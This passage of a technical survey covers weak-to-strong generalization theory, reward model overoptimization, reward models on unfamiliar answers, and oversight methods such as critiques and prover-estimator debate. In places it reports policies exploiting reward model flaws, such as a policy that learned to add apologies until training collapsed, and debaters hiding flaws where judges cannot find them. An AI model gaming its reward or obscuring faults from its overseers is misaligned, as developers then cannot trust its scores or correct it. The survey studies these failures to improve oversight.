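In one example, the teacher is a crude rule for labelling film reviews. It labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse is true, and otherwise gives no label. A student that only counts words can copy this rule perfectly by ignoring every other word. It then repeats all the rule's mistakes and can only guess about reviews that contain neither word. A student that starts from a pretrained representation of meaning can't so easily give opposite labels to "an incredible waste of time" and "a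 horrible waste of time". The rule correctly labels the second phrase negative, and the student is likely to label the first negative too.

The theorem makes this precise with a condition called expansion. Each review has neighbours, such as its paraphrases. Among reviews with the same true label, take any sufficiently large group U that the teacher labelled correctly. Expansion by a factor c means that

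share of the mislabelled reviews that are neighbours of U > c · (U's share of the correctly labelled reviews)

Suppose c is 0.8 and the student gets 90% of the correctly labelled reviews right. If it always gives neighbours the same label, it must also get more than 72% of the mislabelled ones right.

Let α be the share of reviews that the teacher mislabels. For a student that always treats neighbours alike, and does not disagree with the teacher too often, the bound is

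student's error ≤ disagreement with the teacher + α · (1 − 3c/2)

When α is 20% and c is 0.8, the student's error rate is at most the rate at which it disagrees with the teacher, minus four percentage points. If it disagrees with the teacher about 15% of reviews, it is wrong about at most 11%. It can't copy the teacher exactly, because it would then be wrong about 20% of reviews, which would violate the bound. It must disagree with the teacher about at least 12% of them.

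A second theorem covers cases that the teacher never labels. These cases must have enough neighbours among both the correctly labelled and the mislabelled ones. For a student that treats neighbours alike,

error on unlabelled cases ≤ (disagreement − cα) / [c(1 − 2α)]

or a small threshold q from the expansion condition, if that is larger. If the teacher mislabels 10% of the cases it labels, the student disagrees with it about 12% of them, and c is 0.8, the student is wrong about at most 6.25% of the unlabelled cases. A rater who skips the hardest programs could therefore still train a model to judge them, as long as those programs resemble easier ones in the right way.

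In tests of the film-review rule, the student corrected the teacher on negative reviews but not on positive ones. The rule mislabelled 11% of the negative reviews it covered, while the student mislabelled about 4% in the worst of five runs. For positive reviews, the rule mislabelled about 33% and the student about 35%. The estimated expansion factor was about 0.85 for negative reviews and 0.50 for positive ones, which fits the theory. The student also did much better than chance on reviews the rule had not labelled.

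Treating similar cases alike can also spread mistakes. A single line may be the only difference between a program with a security hole and one without, and a student that treats the two as neighbours will give both the same label. Expansion fails completely if raters misjudge every program with a certain kind of hole, because those programs then have no correctly labelled neighbours with the same true label.

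### Teachers and students with different features

Students can also gain when their features differ from the teacher's, even if both models can represent the task well. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, give the example of recognising a car's make. The teacher relies on the car's shape, and the student on the logo. The teacher learned from noisy labels, so it has picked up some false associations between shapes and makes. These have little to do with logos, so for the student they act like random mistakes, which average out over many cars.

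Let d_w and d_s be the numbers of features the teacher and student use, and d_both the number they share. The teacher learned from n noisy labels and then labelled N examples for the student. Leaving out a common factor, the errors caused by noise are

teacher: d_w / n
student: d_both / n + (d_s / N) · (d_w − d_both) / n

If the teacher uses 100 features and the student uses 50, with 20 in common, and the student trains on N = 1,000 of the teacher's labels, the teacher's error is 100/n and the student's is 24/n, where n is the number of examples the teacher trained on. More labels from this teacher could not bring the student's error below 20/n, because the student inherits all the noise in the shared features. A student with all 100 of the teacher's features would do no better than the teacher. This analysis covers errors from noise in the teacher's own training, not misconceptions that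 more data wouldn't correct.

A student can even learn to use a feature that its teacher can't use at all. In *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025), an image of a dog can show an easy signal, such as a face, a hard one, such as a tail, or both. The teacher has to guess when an image shows only the tail. Many images show both, and the teacher labels those correctly from the face. The student learns from these labels that tails also go with "dog", and can then recognise a dog from its tail alone. The proof requires images with both signals to be much more common than images with only the hard one.

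In the same way, raters who notice only crashes might train a model to recognise a subtle coding fault, if the fault often causes a crash while they are watching. If the fault only causes damage months later, their labels don't connect it with anything bad. Too little data can also make the student memorise irrelevant details. Oh and colleagues found that, with plenty of data, the student corrected the teacher's mistakes early in training, but fell back almost to the teacher's level if training continued until it fitted every label.

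### How far a student can improve

Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, showed that a student can beat its teacher just by being larger and stopping training early. Both models are networks with a random, fixed first layer, and the student's first layer is wider. The student learns prominent patterns before faint ones. If the truth is a prominent pattern and the teacher's mistakes are mostly faint ones, a student that stops at the right time has learned the truth but few of the mistakes.

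They also proved a limit on the gain. On a scale where always answering zero has an error of 1,

student's error ≥ a constant · (teacher's error)²

A simple case shows where the square comes from. Suppose a teacher has an error of 0.20 and its only limitation is its width. It reproduces the true pattern at 80% strength, which accounts for 0.2² = 0.04 of the error, and adds false patterns that account for the other 0.16. If the student learns the true pattern 100 times as fast as the false ones, its error is about 0.043 at a well-chosen time, but rises back to about 0.198 after 100 times as much training. The error can't fall below 0.04, because this kind of training can remove false patterns but can't restore the true one to full strength.

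A teacher with an error of 0.10 could therefore have a student with an error as low as about 0.01, while a teacher with an error of 0.90 can't bring its student much below 0.81. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) showed that students can reach this limit when the truth is a single simple pattern. Their result relies on an approximation that closely matched their simulations. If the truth combines patterns of different complexity, the student may fall short because no single time to stop training suits all of them.

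The limit applies to these networks and to squared error. Wu and Sahai, in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (2025), studied classification with a teacher whose labels are close to random guesses. Depending on the conditions, the student either generalizes well or also ends up guessing. Many barely informative labels can be enough for classification, where the student only has to put each example on the correct side of a boundary.

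### When errors remain however many labels there are

Showing that a student beats its teacher is a much weaker result than showing that it learns the truth. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, from August 2025, proves that two common methods can leave an error that no amount of data removes. The paper treats a language model as a mixture of ways of answering, and fine-tuning as a change in their proportions.

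Suppose a strong model answers formally 80% of the time and in a friendly style 20%, and a developer wants only the friendly style. A weak model provides friendly answers that contain factual mistakes. Training the strong model directly on these answers transfers the mistakes along with the style. Label refinement instead shows the strong model some of the weak model's answers, then trains it on new answers it writes in response. This avoids most of the mistakes, but the examples may raise the share of friendly answers only to 95%, so the new training data still contains some formal ones.

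The paper also describes an idealized procedure that does converge to the truth. It uses the weak model's answers only to identify the style the developer wants, then takes the content from the strong model's own answers in that style. This works only if the procedure can identify the styles and match them between the two models. In a small test with GPT-4o-mini, direct training reduced accuracy and refinement transferred the style incompletely. A rough version of the idealized procedure avoided both problems, but the authors doubt that the procedure is practical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

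### Identical models and less accurate teachers

Most of these theories give the student some advantage, such as better features or a well-chosen stopping time. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) study a student without such an advantage. The student and teacher are the same kind of linear model, trained by the same rule until they fit their data exactly. The student can still outperform the teacher if it is trained on the right number of the teacher's labels.

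A student trained on too few labels doesn't learn enough of the truth, while one trained on as many labels as it has parameters reproduces the teacher exactly. Between these extremes, the labels mostly determine the student's answers along the directions in which the inputs vary most. If the truth lies mainly along those directions and the teacher's noise is spread more evenly, the student learns more of the truth than of the noise. The useful range of label counts depends on the noise and on how the inputs vary, and sometimes there are two separate ranges.

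So a student can beat its teacher without differing from it, but only if the truth and the teacher's errors differ. The result also goes against the usual advice to collect more data, since extra labels from the same teacher can eventually remove the gain. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite an earlier study of language models that found the same pattern. They also analyse a student with more features than its teacher. In that case, extra labels can help or harm, depending on whether labels or features are scarcer.

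Which teacher to use is a separate problem. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, a paper from November, show that the most accurate teacher may not be the best one. For a student that learns weighted sums of fixed features, only errors that those features can express reach the student. Suppose the features can express the truth exactly, and two teachers make the following errors:

| Teacher | Error the student can express | Error it cannot express | Teacher's total error | Student's error |
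|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

Teacher B makes three times as much error as teacher A, but B's student makes a quarter as much error as A's student. A developer who chose raters by their accuracy alone could therefore choose the wrong ones.

Finding the better teacher requires some correct labels. Li and Cai construct two possible worlds with identical inputs, teachers' labels and resulting students. Training on the first teacher's labels raises the error by 1 in one world and lowers it by 3 in the other. Both changes happen because the student can't express one component of the teacher's answers. That component is part of the truth in the first world and a mistake in the second. A modest number of correct labels can distinguish the two worlds, but no amount of unlabelled data or trial training can. The number of labels needed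 to choose among teachers depends on what remains unknown about their differences, not on the size of the student.

### Why these gains are compatible with the lower bounds

The two-point floor, which limits how well any learner can do when two possible targets would produce the same labels, still applies to every student described here. Suppose that, in squared distance, the teacher's labels are 0.20 from each of two targets, the targets are 0.40 apart, and the student can represent both. If the student is 0.05 from the labels, the misfit inequality guarantees that it is within 0.15 of whichever target is right. No student can be within less than 0.10 of both targets, because even the midpoint between them is 0.10 from each. The student has removed only the part of the teacher's error that would be an error under either target.

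To get closer to the right target, the student needs information that the labels do not contain. These theorems supply it by assuming that the student's features can express the truth but not the mistakes, that correctly labelled cases have the right neighbours, or that the truth is a more prominent pattern than the noise. A real model would have to get it from pretraining and from the kinds of solution that training tends to find first, if these make the truth a more natural rule for the model than its raters' mistakes.

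A student's initial preference for the truth has to be strong enough to outweigh the labels that contradict it. Suppose a student starts with odds of a million to one in favour of the sound rule over a mistaken one, and treats each label as independent and 90% likely to be right. Each label that fits only the mistaken rule shifts the odds towards that rule by a factor of nine, so the student will favour the mistaken rule once these labels outnumber those that fit only the sound rule by seven. If raters make the same mistake consistently, a large dataset contains thousands of such labels. A learner that allowed for shared mistakes could discount them, but training that rewards only agreement with the labels doesn't encourage this. This is why so many of these results depend on stopping early or limiting the number of labels.

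### Students that model human error well

A student may not beat its teacher if it can learn human mistakes as easily as the truth. Suppose a program's true quality is its soundness s, but raters are also swayed by its polish p and score it s + 0.45p. If s and p are unrelated and each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the raters' mean squared error is 0.45², or about 0.20. A student that can represent only soundness will learn the true quality exactly, but one that can also represent polish will fit the raters' scores perfectly and inherit their whole error.

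The other explanations fail for the same reason. If a model's representation groups together programs that would fool a rater, those programs may have few neighbours that raters judged correctly. If the model has all the features behind the raters' errors, those errors won't act like random noise in training. And if it learns the raters' mistakes as fast as the truth, early stopping can't separate them. In the network example with a teacher's error of 0.20, a student that learned both at the same speed would be no better than the teacher at any stopping time.

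A language model may well be a student of this kind, since it can learn from human text to predict people's mistakes, as the human-imitating reporter does. But the same text contains many corrections of those mistakes, so the truth may be just as familiar to the model. None of the theorems predicts whether a large model would learn the mistakes or the truth first.

Developers can restrict what a student learns from labels, for example by training only its last layer or stopping early. This helps if it stops the student from learning the raters' errors, but hurts if it stops the student from learning the right answers. In Li and Cai's two worlds, only correct labels can show which has happened. This is easiest to check on questions that specialists can answer, because a developer can buy a few expert labels and compare the student's answers with them, but no such labels exist for work that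 nobody can judge reliably.

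## How reward models behave on answers unlike their training data

Developers use reward models to score answers that no rater has seen. These answers can differ from the training data in three ways. They may respond to new kinds of prompt, or come from another dataset with its own style and raters. They may come from a model more capable than the ones whose answers the raters compared. Or training may favour them because the reward model scores them highly, just as Best-of-N keeps the top-scoring answer.

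When a policy starts to outperform its raters, its answers differ from the reward model's training data in three ways at once. They form a new dataset, receive high scores and come from a more capable author. Researchers have mostly studied these changes separately, and know far less about the effect of more capable authors than about the other two.

### Why high-scoring answers are the hardest case

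New prompts and more capable authors can make a reward model less accurate, but selecting answers by score systematically favours the ones it overrates. Suppose that one in 1,000 of a policy's answers is worthless but gets the reward model's top score. A developer who checks 100 random answers has a 90% chance of seeing none of these. Best-of-1,000 sampling draws at least one about 63% of the time, and then always chooses one. Once reinforcement learning finds such an answer, it also makes similar ones more common.

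*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy found this pattern and exploited it until training collapsed. Few ordinary answers contain apologies, so a flaw like this may barely reduce a reward model's accuracy on them, and a test on ordinary answers could easily miss it.

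Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, proved that low error on the training data does not ensure low regret. As with the coverage bounds, a policy may concentrate on the few answers that the reward model overrates. If the only overrated answer makes up 1% of the data, the average error is at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the trained policy may give that answer every time.

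A low average error guarantees low regret if the error is small enough compared with the probability of the rarest answer. Let ε be the average error on the data and p the lowest probability that the data gives to any answer. The reward model can prefer a worse answer to the best one only if it overrates the worse answer or underrates the best, so the regret (the difference in true reward between the two) is at most the sum of those errors. Each error has a weight of at least p in the average, so their sum is at most ε/p. With three equally common answers and an average error of 0.01, the regret can't exceed 0.03. But a language model gives some answers such tiny probabilities that no reward model will ever be accurate enough for this guarantee to help.

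### Overoptimization measured against a known standard

The theorem allows for failure but does not predict how soon it occurs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the classic measurements. Collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive, so the researchers replaced the raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score, called the gold reward, as the truth. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the answer it scored higher. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimized policies against the smaller models and tracked both the smaller models' scores and the gold reward.

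The smaller model's score kept rising as optimization continued, but the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fitted the gold reward well:

Best-of-N: R = d · (α − β · d)
reinforcement learning: R = d · (α − β · log d)

The constant α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimization reduces it. Their values depend on the reward model and the optimization method.

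For Best-of-N, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N. With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2, which is a divergence of d² = 4 and corresponds to N ≈ 147. The gain there is 1 point. At N = 60,000, d is about 3.2 and the gain has fallen to about 0.66. At about 24 million samples the gain is zero, so the selected answer is on average no better than the first answer the model would have given. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the divergence at the peak is about 7.4 and the gain is about 1.36.

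Gao and colleagues chose the Best-of-N formula using results up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their policies could improve for longer. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons raised the gold reward substantially, while going through the same comparisons four times made no difference.

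Random errors cannot explain why the gold reward falls, at least if they follow a bell curve. Suppose the smaller model's score is the gold reward plus independent noise with half the gold reward's variance. An answer that scores 3 points above average then has a gold reward about 2 points above average. Answers selected for high scores are always worse on average than their scores indicate, but a higher score still means a better answer on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers outside the range of the training data, such as answers so long that extra length no longer makes them better.

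Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the more capable one did not overoptimize more. The larger policy started out better and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. This is mildly reassuring for a policy that surpasses its raters, but the evidence comes from two sizes of an old model. The researchers thought neither was capable enough to manipulate its reward model deliberately, and warned that the curves may not hold for models that are.

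A KL penalty acted like stopping training early. It did not raise the gold reward at any given divergence, although the researchers suspected that this depended on their settings. Retraining the reward model along the way should work better. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, reinforcement learning over a distance of d = 4 gains about 1.2 points. Four steps of d = 1, with a new reward model for each, gain 1 point each and 4 in total, if each new reward model is as reliable for its policy as the first was for the original policy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that retraining on fresh human feedback slows overoptimization, but that the gains shrink from round to round.

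Overoptimization also occurs in methods without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured how often GPT-4 preferred the answers of models trained with DPO and similar methods. The curve used for reinforcement learning fit these results with about half the error of a simple quadratic. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, but correcting for length did not remove the overoptimization.

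The labels in all of Gao and colleagues' experiments were correct by definition, so the curves show only the effect of estimation error, not judgement error. The researchers acknowledge this limitation.

### What more comparisons buy

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias repeated this kind of experiment with newer models in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (September 2026) to find out how the peak depends on the amount of data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the reward models they trained on its labels were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt. They then applied Best-of-N, with N up to 8,192, to 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold reward each reward model achieved.

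The peak grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. This quantity rises only from about 2.5 to 3.6 between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and another rise of the same size would take about 1.2 billion. The slow growth is more certain than the exact formula. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted almost equally well, while M and √M fitted much worse. The same trend appeared with noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the noiseless ones.

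The theory behind the formula treats the rewards of different answers as independent draws from a bell curve. A comparison then provides no information about any answer outside the pair, and the gain over the starting policy is at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of the rewards, K is the KL divergence, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. With 300,000 comparisons and a p of one in 1,000, the logarithm is about 6.4. A policy whose KL divergence exceeds 6.4 can't gain more from this data, however capable it is, and is likely to start exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

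Real answers share features, so a comparison between two of them usually provides information about others. This makes the theory too pessimistic as a general limit. But the reward models in the experiment could also use shared features, and they still improved very slowly. The experiment used no human labels, and Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy. They did not train a policy that might learn to write new kinds of answers.

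### Reward models tested on other preference datasets

Weak-to-strong experiments usually test a reward model on comparisons from the dataset it was trained on. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) instead tested it on other datasets with the same broad aim, either helpfulness (HelpSteer3, Anthropic Helpful and UltraFeedback) or harmlessness (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). As in earlier experiments, a small model trained on the original labels supervised a larger student. The two models had 1 billion and 8 billion parameters in the Llama pair, and 1.7 billion and 8 billion in the Qwen3 pair.

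This table shows accuracy for the Llama models. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Reward model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Weak supervisor, trained on HelpSteer3 | 74.0% | 53.0% | 63.9% |
| Student, trained on the supervisor's labels | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| Large model, trained on HelpSteer3's original labels | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Large model, trained on the dataset being tested | 79.3% | 72.6% | 77.3% |

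The student was reasonably accurate on HelpSteer3 but hardly better than chance on Anthropic Helpful. Weak labels were only part of the reason, because a large model trained on HelpSteer3's original labels scored 61.0% on Anthropic Helpful. Averaged over all the experiments, moving to another dataset lowered accuracy by 5.2 points even with the original labels, and ordinary weak supervision lowered it by another 1.2 points.

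Some of that loss may have causes other than a failure to generalize. HelpSteer3's prompts are more than three times as long as Anthropic Helpful's. The labels for Anthropic Helpful come from people choosing between responses, while those for UltraFeedback come from GPT-4's ratings. If two groups of judges apply different standards, a reward model that has learned one group's standards exactly will still get some of the other group's labels wrong. Le and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate these causes.

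They measured transfer in three ways. The raw gain is the student's accuracy minus the supervisor's on the original dataset, and the out-of-distribution gain is the same difference on another dataset. The net transfer score is the out-of-distribution gain minus any amount by which the student falls short of its supervisor on the original dataset. This deduction matters for SEAM, a method they tested in which the strong model writes reasons for each label and the weak model makes the final choice. A Llama student trained this way on HelpSteer3 beat its supervisor by 9.95 points on Anthropic Helpful but fell 15.67 points behind it on HelpSteer3, giving a net transfer score of −5.72.

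The usual measure, performance gap recovered (PGR), can be badly misleading here. Le and colleagues trained a Qwen student on PKU-SafeRLHF with the confidence loss that Burns and colleagues introduced, and its PGR was 1,537.5%. The supervisor's accuracy was 87.97%, the student's was 89.20%, and that of the large model trained on the original labels was 88.05%. The calculation is therefore

PGR = (89.20 − 87.97) / (88.05 − 87.97) = 1.23 / 0.08 = 15.375

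The student gained just over a point, but the formula divides that gain by a gap of 0.08 points. Accuracy varied by about half a point between training runs, so a gap that small can't be distinguished from zero. If the large model had scored 87.95%, the same student would have had a PGR of −6,150%.

On Anthropic Harmless, this student was 0.39 points less accurate than its supervisor. That loss is also within the variation between runs, so it is weak evidence that training did harm. But it does show that a student can have a very large PGR on one dataset and not improve on its supervisor on a related one. PGR is informative only when the gap in its denominator is large compared with the noise.

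Le and colleagues' remedy, ANCHOR, assumes that the strong model already represents much of what makes a response good, and that training on one dataset can damage those representations. They keep a frozen copy of the original model and add a penalty for moving the student's internal activations away from the copy's. In the Llama example, this raised the student's accuracy from 54.4% to 61.2% on Anthropic Helpful, from 68.7% to 71.8% on UltraFeedback, and to 77.6% on HelpSteer3. Across all the experiments, ANCHOR was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons. On other datasets, it reduced the average loss caused by weak labels from 1.2 points to 0.2.

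It still failed for the Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3, which scored 56.8% on Anthropic Helpful, 2.6 points below its supervisor. Changing the penalty's strength or the layer it applied to did not help. The large Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3's original labels also scored slightly below the weak supervisor on that test. Better use of weak labels can't fix a case where the original labels also mislead a strong model.

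A supervisor can also face inputs unlike its training data. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, a weak image classifier labelled pictures with kinds of distortion, such as blur, that were absent from its training data. For 11 of 19 kinds of distortion, the student trained on these labels was less accurate than the supervisor. The paper compares this with a radiologist reading scans from an unfamiliar machine. Raters judging a type of work they have never seen before are in a similar position.

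Le and colleagues tested only briefly whether better accuracy leads to better choices. They used the Llama reward models to choose among four responses to UltraFeedback prompts. For the model trained on HelpSteer3, ANCHOR raised the share of correct choices from 45.2% to 48.9%. Best-of-4 corresponds to a KL divergence of only about 0.6, so this test applies much less optimization pressure than the amount that caused overoptimization in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

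### Whether reward models extrapolate better than policies

Developers who train a separate reward model usually get better policies than those who use DPO on the same comparisons. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that both methods lead to the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions and training finds the exact optimum. They also point out that a popular explanation for the gap, that reward models generalize better to unfamiliar answers, would be odd. The reward model and the policy often start from the same network and learn from the same data, and passing the data through a reward model can lose information about the raters' preferences but can't add any.

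Swamy and colleagues compared two ways of training Pythia models, a family of small open language models, to summarize Reddit posts. In the first, they trained a policy directly on human comparisons with direct preference optimization (DPO). In the second, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same network. For each post, they then sampled 25 summaries from a policy, used the reward model to pick the best and worst, and trained on those pairs with DPO. The two procedures differed only in their training pairs, but GPT-4o preferred the summaries from the second more often, by about 10 to 12 percentage points. The second procedure also improved a policy that had already been through DPO on the human comparisons.

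The researchers compared three kinds of scorer to test whether reward models judge unfamiliar answers better. One was an ordinary reward model, which reads a whole summary and outputs a number. Another added up the log-probabilities that a trained policy gave to each token. The third was the reward implied by DPO, which also compares those probabilities with the reference policy's. Each scorer picked the summary it rated highest from N new ones. At larger N, the ordinary reward model's picks were the best and the DPO reward's were the worst.

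The three scorers ranked in the same order on held-out comparisons from the original dataset as on the new summaries. The ordinary reward model may therefore have done better on new summaries because it had learned the familiar ones better, not because it is especially able to extrapolate. That leaves open why it learns more from the same data.

Swamy and colleagues argue that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A network needs fewer examples to learn a simple rule than a complicated one, so the reward model learns more from the comparisons than the policy does. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that are best for some simple reward. As evidence, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy chose summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy. They also tested two tasks where judging should be no simpler than writing. Using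 a reward model improved the win rate by at most about one point when summaries were only two words long, and not at all when the reward was the overlap with a particular reference summary. They grant that other factors contribute, including DPO's weaker control over responses outside the data, which Song and colleagues emphasised.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) argues instead that rewards computed from a policy's probabilities are weak because they rely on superficial cues in word choice. A good paraphrase may then get a low score only because its words are unusual. The two explanations lead to different predictions about work beyond the raters' ability. If ordinary reward models do well because judging is simple, their advantage should shrink on tasks such as approving a long program, where judging is nearly as hard as writing. Their advantage could survive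 on such tasks if it comes from depending less on wording.

A bias toward simple rules helps a reward model only if the true standard is simple, and "longer is better" is simpler than almost any sound standard for judging summaries.

A reward model that is more accurate than another on familiar data can be less accurate elsewhere. *GRAM* (2025) compared reward models that output a number with generative ones, which read both responses and write down which is better. The models that output a number were more accurate on new comparisons from the training source, but the generative models were more accurate on RewardBench, a public benchmark of about 3,000 comparisons. Like other benchmarks of this type, RewardBench uses a fixed set of responses, so it can show how a reward model performs on new data, but not how it performs when training pushes a policy towards its errors.

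### When the author is more capable than the training data

The most direct way to test a reward model on answers from a model that surpasses its raters would be to train the reward model on comparisons of weaker models' answers and then have it judge a stronger model's. In 2023, Burns and colleagues noted that some responses in their preference data could come from people or stronger models, which might leak knowledge of what good answers look like. They suggested collecting responses only from weaker models, but left this for future work.

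Such a test also needs trustworthy labels for the stronger model's answers, so studies of reward models use answers that can be checked against an answer key or judged by people or a larger model. These studies can measure whether a reward model correctly applies a sound standard to unfamiliar answers, but not what it does when the raters' own standard is wrong for those answers.

The closest available evidence comes from *Variation in Verification* (2025), in which 15 language models judged whether solutions written by 15 models of varying ability were correct. The judges accepted nearly all the correct solutions, especially those by stronger models. But mistakes were harder to catch when stronger models made them. Weak models often contradicted themselves, which made their solutions easy to reject. Stronger models made fewer of these visible errors.

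Suppose a judge accepts 95% of correct solutions. A weak author is right half the time, and the judge misses 20% of its mistakes. A strong author is right 90% of the time, but the judge misses 60% of its mistakes. About 93% of the strong author's accepted solutions are correct, compared with about 83% of the weak author's, even though the judge is worse at catching the strong author's mistakes. If a developer trains the strong author on these verdicts, most of its mistakes earn the same reward as correct solutions.

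These judges were general language models, not reward models trained on comparisons. A reward model trained only on weak models' answers might do worse, because it could learn to rely on visible errors that strong models no longer make. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that a judge can be excellent at catching random errors and still miss those that a particular model tends to make. It concludes that developers should test a judge on mistakes made by the model it will supervise, not on artificial mistakes or those of another model.

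Even that test can mislead, because a sound checker can appear to get worse when the policy improves. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) shows this in an experiment where solutions to school mathematics problems needed both the right answer and the right format to succeed, and one checker judged only the format. The researchers measured how often this checker scored a successful solution above a failed one, counting ties as half. As training raised the policy's success rate from 30% to 65%, the checker's figure fell from 92% to 51%, barely better than chance. But it still recognised 99.5% of the solutions with the wrong format.

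The mixture of failures had changed. Before training, 16% of the failed solutions had the right format, and afterwards 96% did. A format checker can't distinguish these from successful solutions, so even a perfect one picks the successful solution only half the time in such comparisons. If q is the share of failures with the right format, a perfect checker's accuracy is 1 − q/2, which is 92% before training and 52% after. A fall in accuracy on a stronger model's answers is therefore not enough to prove that a reward model extrapolates badly. The developer also has to know which kinds of mistake the answers contain.

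Misreading the fall can lead developers to retrain the checker on the improved policy's outputs, much as online preference training keeps collecting new labels, and this can damage the checker. In experiments with electrocardiogram data, retraining made a checker worse at catching the faults that the policy had learned to avoid. The checker also did worse on outputs from another model, which still had those faults. Cieślak and Łubiński prevented this by keeping examples of the old faults in the new training data.

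## Assisted judging and checks that do not depend on the rater

If raters misjudge a model's best work, a developer can help them judge better, for example by showing them another model's criticism of each answer. The developer can also base the reward on something other than a rater's judgment, such as the result of running a program.

Helping raters can make their verdicts more accurate by shrinking their blind spots. It does little for coverage, because each assisted verdict takes longer and raters judge fewer answers. An outside check can fix both accuracy and coverage for whatever it measures, because its result does not depend on what raters notice and a computer can apply it to every new answer as the policy changes.

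### Critiques and smaller questions

The simplest kind of help is a critique, in which a model points out possible faults in an answer. Raters can often confirm a fault they would have missed on their own, like the bug in Leike's example.

Decomposition divides one hard judgement into several easier ones. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, gives the example of a book summary. A rater who has not read the book cannot check the summary, but can check a summary of one page against that page. Other raters can then check each chapter summary against the page summaries, and the book summary against the chapter summaries.

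Splitting a task into pieces works only if the faults are visible in the pieces. A detail on page 12 may matter only because of how the book ends. The rater who checks page 12 has no reason to object if the summary omits that detail, and later raters never see the page. Software has the same problem when every function works alone but two interfere. According to BlueDot, little safety research was still exploring direct decomposition by early 2024, because so many problems are hard to divide into simple parts.

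### How a debate narrows a dispute

Debate, which OpenAI researchers proposed in 2018, combines critique with decomposition. Two models argue for opposite answers, and a judge decides which one is right. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate about a large code change. One model writes the code, and the other claims that one of its functions returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model defends the function by tracing it step by step. The second disputes a single step, a call to a library function. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the live system runs a different version of the library. The judge can settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without understanding the rest of the code.

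In a debate between two models, the critic has to find the faulty step in the other model's argument. Suppose a model claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. The model divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. A standard test quickly shows that the number is not prime, so both models can tell that at least one of the ten claims is false. But to show which one, the critic would have to find a factor, and no published method can do that in a practical amount of time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it also appeared in earlier experiments with people.

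Their protocol no longer requires the critic to find the flaw. It has two players, a prover and an estimator:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is "yes". The prover earns a small reward that depends on how strongly this probability supports its answer.
2. The prover breaks its argument into a few subclaims, and the estimator gives each one a probability of being true.
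3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. The prover breaks that subclaim down in the same way, and the process repeats until a claim is small enough for a person to judge.
5. In each round, the prover gains the size of the estimator's error if it named the right direction, and loses that amount if it named the wrong one. The estimator's later probabilities serve as the standard for its earlier ones, and the human verdict serves as the standard in the last round.

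Suppose that one of ten subclaims is false and neither model can identify it. The estimator assigns each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover challenges one of these probabilities as too low and a person then judges that subclaim, the prover gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. Its average gain is zero, so it no longer benefits from hiding a flaw where nobody can find it.

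The guarantee assumes that people judge the smallest claims correctly. An honest prover must also know the right answer to every subclaim, and its argument must be stable, which means that

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ · ε

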